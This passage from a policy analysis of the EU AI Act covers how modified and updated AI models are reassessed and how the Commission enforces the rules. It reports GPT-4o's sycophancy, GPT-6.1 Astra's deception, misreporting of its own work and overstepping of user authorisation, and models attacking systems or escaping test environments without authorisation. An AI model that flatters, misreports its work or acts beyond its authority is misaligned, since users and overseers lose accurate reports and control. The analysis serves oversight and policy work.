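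Licence terms are easy to add but hard to enforce. They can also affect a model's legal status, because the Commission doesn't regard a licence as free and open-source if it restricts modification, though it accepts proportionate safety terms that limit use in dangerous applications. Losing open-source status matters less to the provider of a systemic-risk model, which can't use the Act's open-source exemptions anyway.

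Placing duties on the original provider also leaves the regulator unable to act against a modifier who ignores them. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself. The Guidelines make this harder in the EU, because a change that another company makes on the original provider's behalf counts as the original provider's own.

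### Liability and voluntary guidance

Courts can hold a careless modifier liable for harm without any new AI law, even if the modification is below the one-third criterion. Liability can cover risks that no legislator thought of, and it costs nothing to companies that cause no harm. It may suit modifiers particularly well, because someone who adapts a model for one field can more easily foresee what might go wrong there.

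The main weakness of liability is that it applies only after the harm. A victim would have to prove that the modifier failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage, usually without access to the model or its training data. Contracts can also shift the cost from one company to the other. Liability is a poor deterrent for the worst outcomes because a small company could never pay for the damage from an epidemic or a long power cut.

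Voluntary guidance would be the quickest option, and Williams and colleagues recommend it as a minimum. It could advise modifiers to choose properly documented models, to assess any modification they suspect has increased the risk, and to release it only if they can reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Original providers could recommend suitable tests and warn modifiers about changes that look dangerous. Small companies could cite the guidance when asking an original provider for information, and courts might use it to decide what reasonable care involves. However, a malicious modifier would ignore it, and a volunteer who shares models online might never see it.

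### Direct duties for modifiers

The case for regulating modifiers directly is that they make the change and often know most about it. A regulator could then stop a dangerous modification without relying on the original provider. Even if modifiers only had to register, regulators would learn how many people modify powerful models and for what purposes.

The main objection is that it would affect so many people. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. If 5% of those clients had fine-tuned a model, and each had done the 240 person-days of testing estimated earlier for the biotechnology firm, the work would have occupied about 1,000 people for a year. There aren't enough qualified testers for that, and poor assessments might be little better than none.

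The cost would also fall unevenly. A bank could pay for an assessment of its customer-service model, while a start-up might abandon its product and a volunteer would stop publishing. Exempting organisations below a certain size would protect them, but a small team can remove a model's refusals as easily as a large team can. Some modifiers also lack the access needed to find or fix a problem.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. They recommend that policymakers monitor such cases and regulate modifiers only if guidance and duties on original providers prove insufficient. This is sensible for common harms such as fake intimate images, but for rare and catastrophic harms it could delay regulation until after the event it should prevent.

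If regulation does become necessary, they propose limiting it to people who modify a model that the law already covers. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe it might have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. These reasons could include a warning from the original provider, a large gain on tasks in a high-risk field, or using a lot of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

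This would probably cover the security company if the original were a systemic-risk model, because the company set out to make the model better at finding flaws. A company that fine-tuned the same model on school maths problems might weaken its refusals, but it would not have done so knowingly, and it could stay outside the rules by never checking whether they had changed.

Regulators could close this loophole by requiring anyone who sells access to a modified systemic-risk model to run a short standard test. The original provider could supply the questions, and the modifier would run them on the original and modified models and report any large difference. The test would miss subtle changes in behaviour, but it would detect a large drop in refusals, and most small companies could afford to run it.

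## How have developers reassessed updated models in practice, and who checks?

An original provider still has its earlier tests and testers when it updates a model, but it can misjudge the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update.

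### The GPT-4o update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, its engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

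The combined model then went through the usual checks.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trials by in-house experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | No reason to block the release |
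| A/B test | How a small group of users react to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few testers were uneasy, but the company decided to rely on the good scores.

The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the update had trained the model on similar clicks. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. An assessor therefore needs at least one test based on a measure that wasn't used in training.

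OpenAI checks for severe risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons when a model might be at the frontier. An update to GPT-4o's personality may not have met that condition, in which case OpenAI would have relied on its earlier results for those risks. That would have been reasonable for knowledge of viruses, which training on users' thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to improve, but harder to defend for harmful manipulation, since a model that tells people what they want to hear may also be good at influencing them.

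The Code did not exist yet. Under it, a material change in propensities can be grounds for a full assessment, but that rule would not have helped before the release because OpenAI didn't know the propensity had changed.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown a problem, and that night the company rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own servers.

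Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let issues such as deception, hallucination and personality block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite some volunteers to try models early, and list known limitations when it announced small updates. It had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance.

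### Anthropic compares updates with a stronger model

Anthropic has judged several updates against a more capable model that it had already assessed. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. However, the card's summary mainly compares it with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against people's intentions, as very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

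This resembles the Code's comparison with a safe reference model, but the Code is stricter because it requires a separate comparison for each systemic risk. Separate comparisons matter because a model that is weaker overall can still be better at finding software flaws.

The safeguards also have to match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two configurations of one model. Anthropic had released earlier models in this class in the same two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Its acceptability therefore depends partly on those safeguards, and a model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards could be riskier. One set of capability tests can serve both configurations, but the provider has to test each set of safeguards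 separately.

The result of a reassessment can depend on which model the developer uses for comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.6, concludes that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, because larger Claude models are more capable. It also rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. The comparison with previous Sonnet models would be more useful to a customer switching from Sonnet 4.6, while the comparison with larger models would better show whether Anthropic had created a new danger.

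The model used for comparison can also change. In May, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 for risks involving chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that it did not go beyond the company's most capable model at the time. Two months later, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, which had come out in between. Each new flagship raises the level that later updates can reach without counting as an advance. This is sound if every flagship has had its own full assessment, but each later judgement then depends on that assessment being right.

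Anthropic also had little time between releases. The cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are dated from 28 May to 1 September, with gaps of 12, 21, 24 and 39 days. The Code considers 20 business days, or four weeks, enough for most individual evaluations, and three of those gaps were shorter than that. Anthropic probably tested several models in parallel, and comparisons with earlier assessments would have saved it some work.

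Readers who rely on a card should check for later editions. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the token budget reported for one test from 1 million to unlimited. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from larger budgets, so anyone who had repeated the test with the 1-million-token limit could have misinterpreted the difference in scores. Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two days, partly because the first edition had described an initial version of one set of safeguards.

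### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The company had designed the model to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking first.

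The model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model that persists with hard tasks may also continue when it should stop and ask for permission. Both habits would raise the score on a test that counts only finished tasks, so a provider that looked only at capabilities could have seen only improvement.

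Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name. Without the evaluations' names or scores, outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether another developer would have found it.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the predecessor itself, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, according to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

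The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, this behaviour may have worsened over two successive releases. The tests were different, so the two changes cannot be added together, but comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor can understate this kind of cumulative change.

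OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve the model because of its behaviour fits the policy the company announced after the GPT-4o episode in 2025, when it released a model despite testers' doubts about its behaviour. This time, the company had formal test results to support holding the model back.

### How much testing does an update get?

A developer has to decide how thoroughly to test an update before it knows how much the model has changed. OpenAI reserves red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, for frontier models and risky new features. The testers it describes for the GPT-4o update were its own experts and a small group of users. GPT-6 Astra underwent internal and external jailbreak testing (attempts to get round its safeguards) as well as the UK institute's simulations. This is a sensible way to use scarce testers, but updates that developers wrongly expect to be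 minor get the least scrutiny. Developers could address this with little effort by running a short set of broad behavioural tests on every update and bringing in outside testers if the results differ from the old version's.

All of these developers were updating their own models. A company like Cursor that builds on another developer's weights would have to do similar work without the original team's experience of how the model normally behaves.

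A system card also doesn't show everything a developer did. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, while the public may get only a high-level summary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that signatories must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years. If a card doesn't mention a test, the developer may still have run it and told the AI Office. An omission is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the developer broke the rules. Outsiders usually can't tell from a card whether an assessment meets the Code's standard.

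### The Commission's powers

The European Commission can ask those questions and insist on answers, using the powers it has had since 2 August 2026. As Mondaq explains, they form a series of increasingly serious steps:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information that show compliance. Each request has to give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
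2. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 3% figure exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. If the biotechnology firm in the earlier example had a turnover of €50 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. A provider that reused old test results without recording why they still applied could therefore find a request both difficult and risky to answer.

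The Commission also wants to check providers' claims for itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models. With access to both versions of a model, it could run the same tests on each and see whether the update increased the risk. It won't have time to do this for every update, so it will have to choose which ones to test.

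Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the panel as a group of 60 independent experts. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to.

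The second ground could be particularly useful for modified models. If a modifier had passed 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission, the panel could raise an alert based on published compute figures, such as those for Cursor's Composer models. The panel would have much less evidence if the modifier had published nothing.

Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own systems can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) if they think the model's provider has broken the rules, including those on sharing information and mitigating systemic risk. A company could complain, for example, if the provider refuses to supply documentation. A complaint can give the AI Office a factual basis for an inquiry, though it doesn't establish a breach. The Commission also has a whistleblower tool, which a provider's employee might use to report doubts about an update that managers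 overruled and automated tests wouldn't record.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to Monday 24 August, which seems more likely than Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office required more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules.

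Security incidents during the summer made the safety questions more urgent. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner had given the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Testing an update for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, so a provider needs to secure the tests before running them.

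Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

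According to KultureGeek, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. A serious incident can be grounds for a new full assessment.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg expects formal investigations to begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to KultureGeek, but the Commission has not announced any. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* quotes the Commission's spokesperson as saying that it has only sent requests and is assessing the answers.

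This process is much slower than the release of new versions. About five months will have passed between the Hugging Face attack and the earliest likely investigation. At the pace of Anthropic's releases between May and September, a provider could release about six new or updated models in that time. The Commission can still punish a poor assessment and make the provider change its methods, but by then most customers may have stopped using the model that prompted the inquiry.

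### Does the Act cover a version still under test?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the models involved in the summer's incidents, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes broader Commission powers, including evaluating models before release.

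The Guidelines also seem to go further than the official did, because they count development before release as part of a model's lifecycle. The case for applying the Act during testing is probably stronger for an original provider's update than for a new model, because the update is legally the same model as the one already on the market. A modifier testing its first model has nothing on the market yet, so it could more easily argue that its duties have not begun. But it would gain little from that argument if it followed the Code, which requires the full assessment before release.

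### Signatories and their taskforce

The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories of the Code on whether they adhere to it. After an update, a signatory should therefore expect questions about whether it applied the Code's triggers, tested to the Code's standard and updated its Model Report. A company that hasn't signed has to persuade the Commission first that its own method is adequate, and then that it followed that method. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, but signing doesn't give them immunity.

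At the signatories' taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risks with data on how people use a released model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The GPT-4o case suggests that such data can be valuable, since OpenAI recognised the problem after about two days of early use, having missed it in testing. But by then everyone with access to the new version had been exposed to the problem, so a provider would do better to release an update to a small group first and check for changes in its behaviour as well as whether users like it.

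The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which could easily matter for updates. A company that has shelved a version over safety concerns will face pressure to reconsider if a rival releases something similar.

CADE does not mention updated or modified models as a separate subject in its account. The taskforce could agree on a common way to report them, with each provider naming the version it used for comparison, listing the tests it repeated and explaining why it kept the other results. The AI Office could then compare updates from different companies, and gradual drift would be easier to see.

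### Has the Commission acted on a modified model?

None of the requests that Mondaq, ECO and KultureGeek describe concerns a model that one company released and another modified. The three sources also mention no notification from a modifier or decision about one. The Commission may have received notifications without announcing them. Article 52(6) requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, so a modified model should eventually appear there if its modifier has notified the Commission and not won an exemption.

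The August requests may also have reached a modifier. A modifier above the one-third criterion has to publish a training-data summary for the data it added, and Mondaq does not name the more than 30 companies that had failed to publish summaries. The AI Office could first learn that a company has become a provider by asking about a missing summary. If the original was a systemic-risk model, or the modification took total training compute past 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office could then request the risk assessment.
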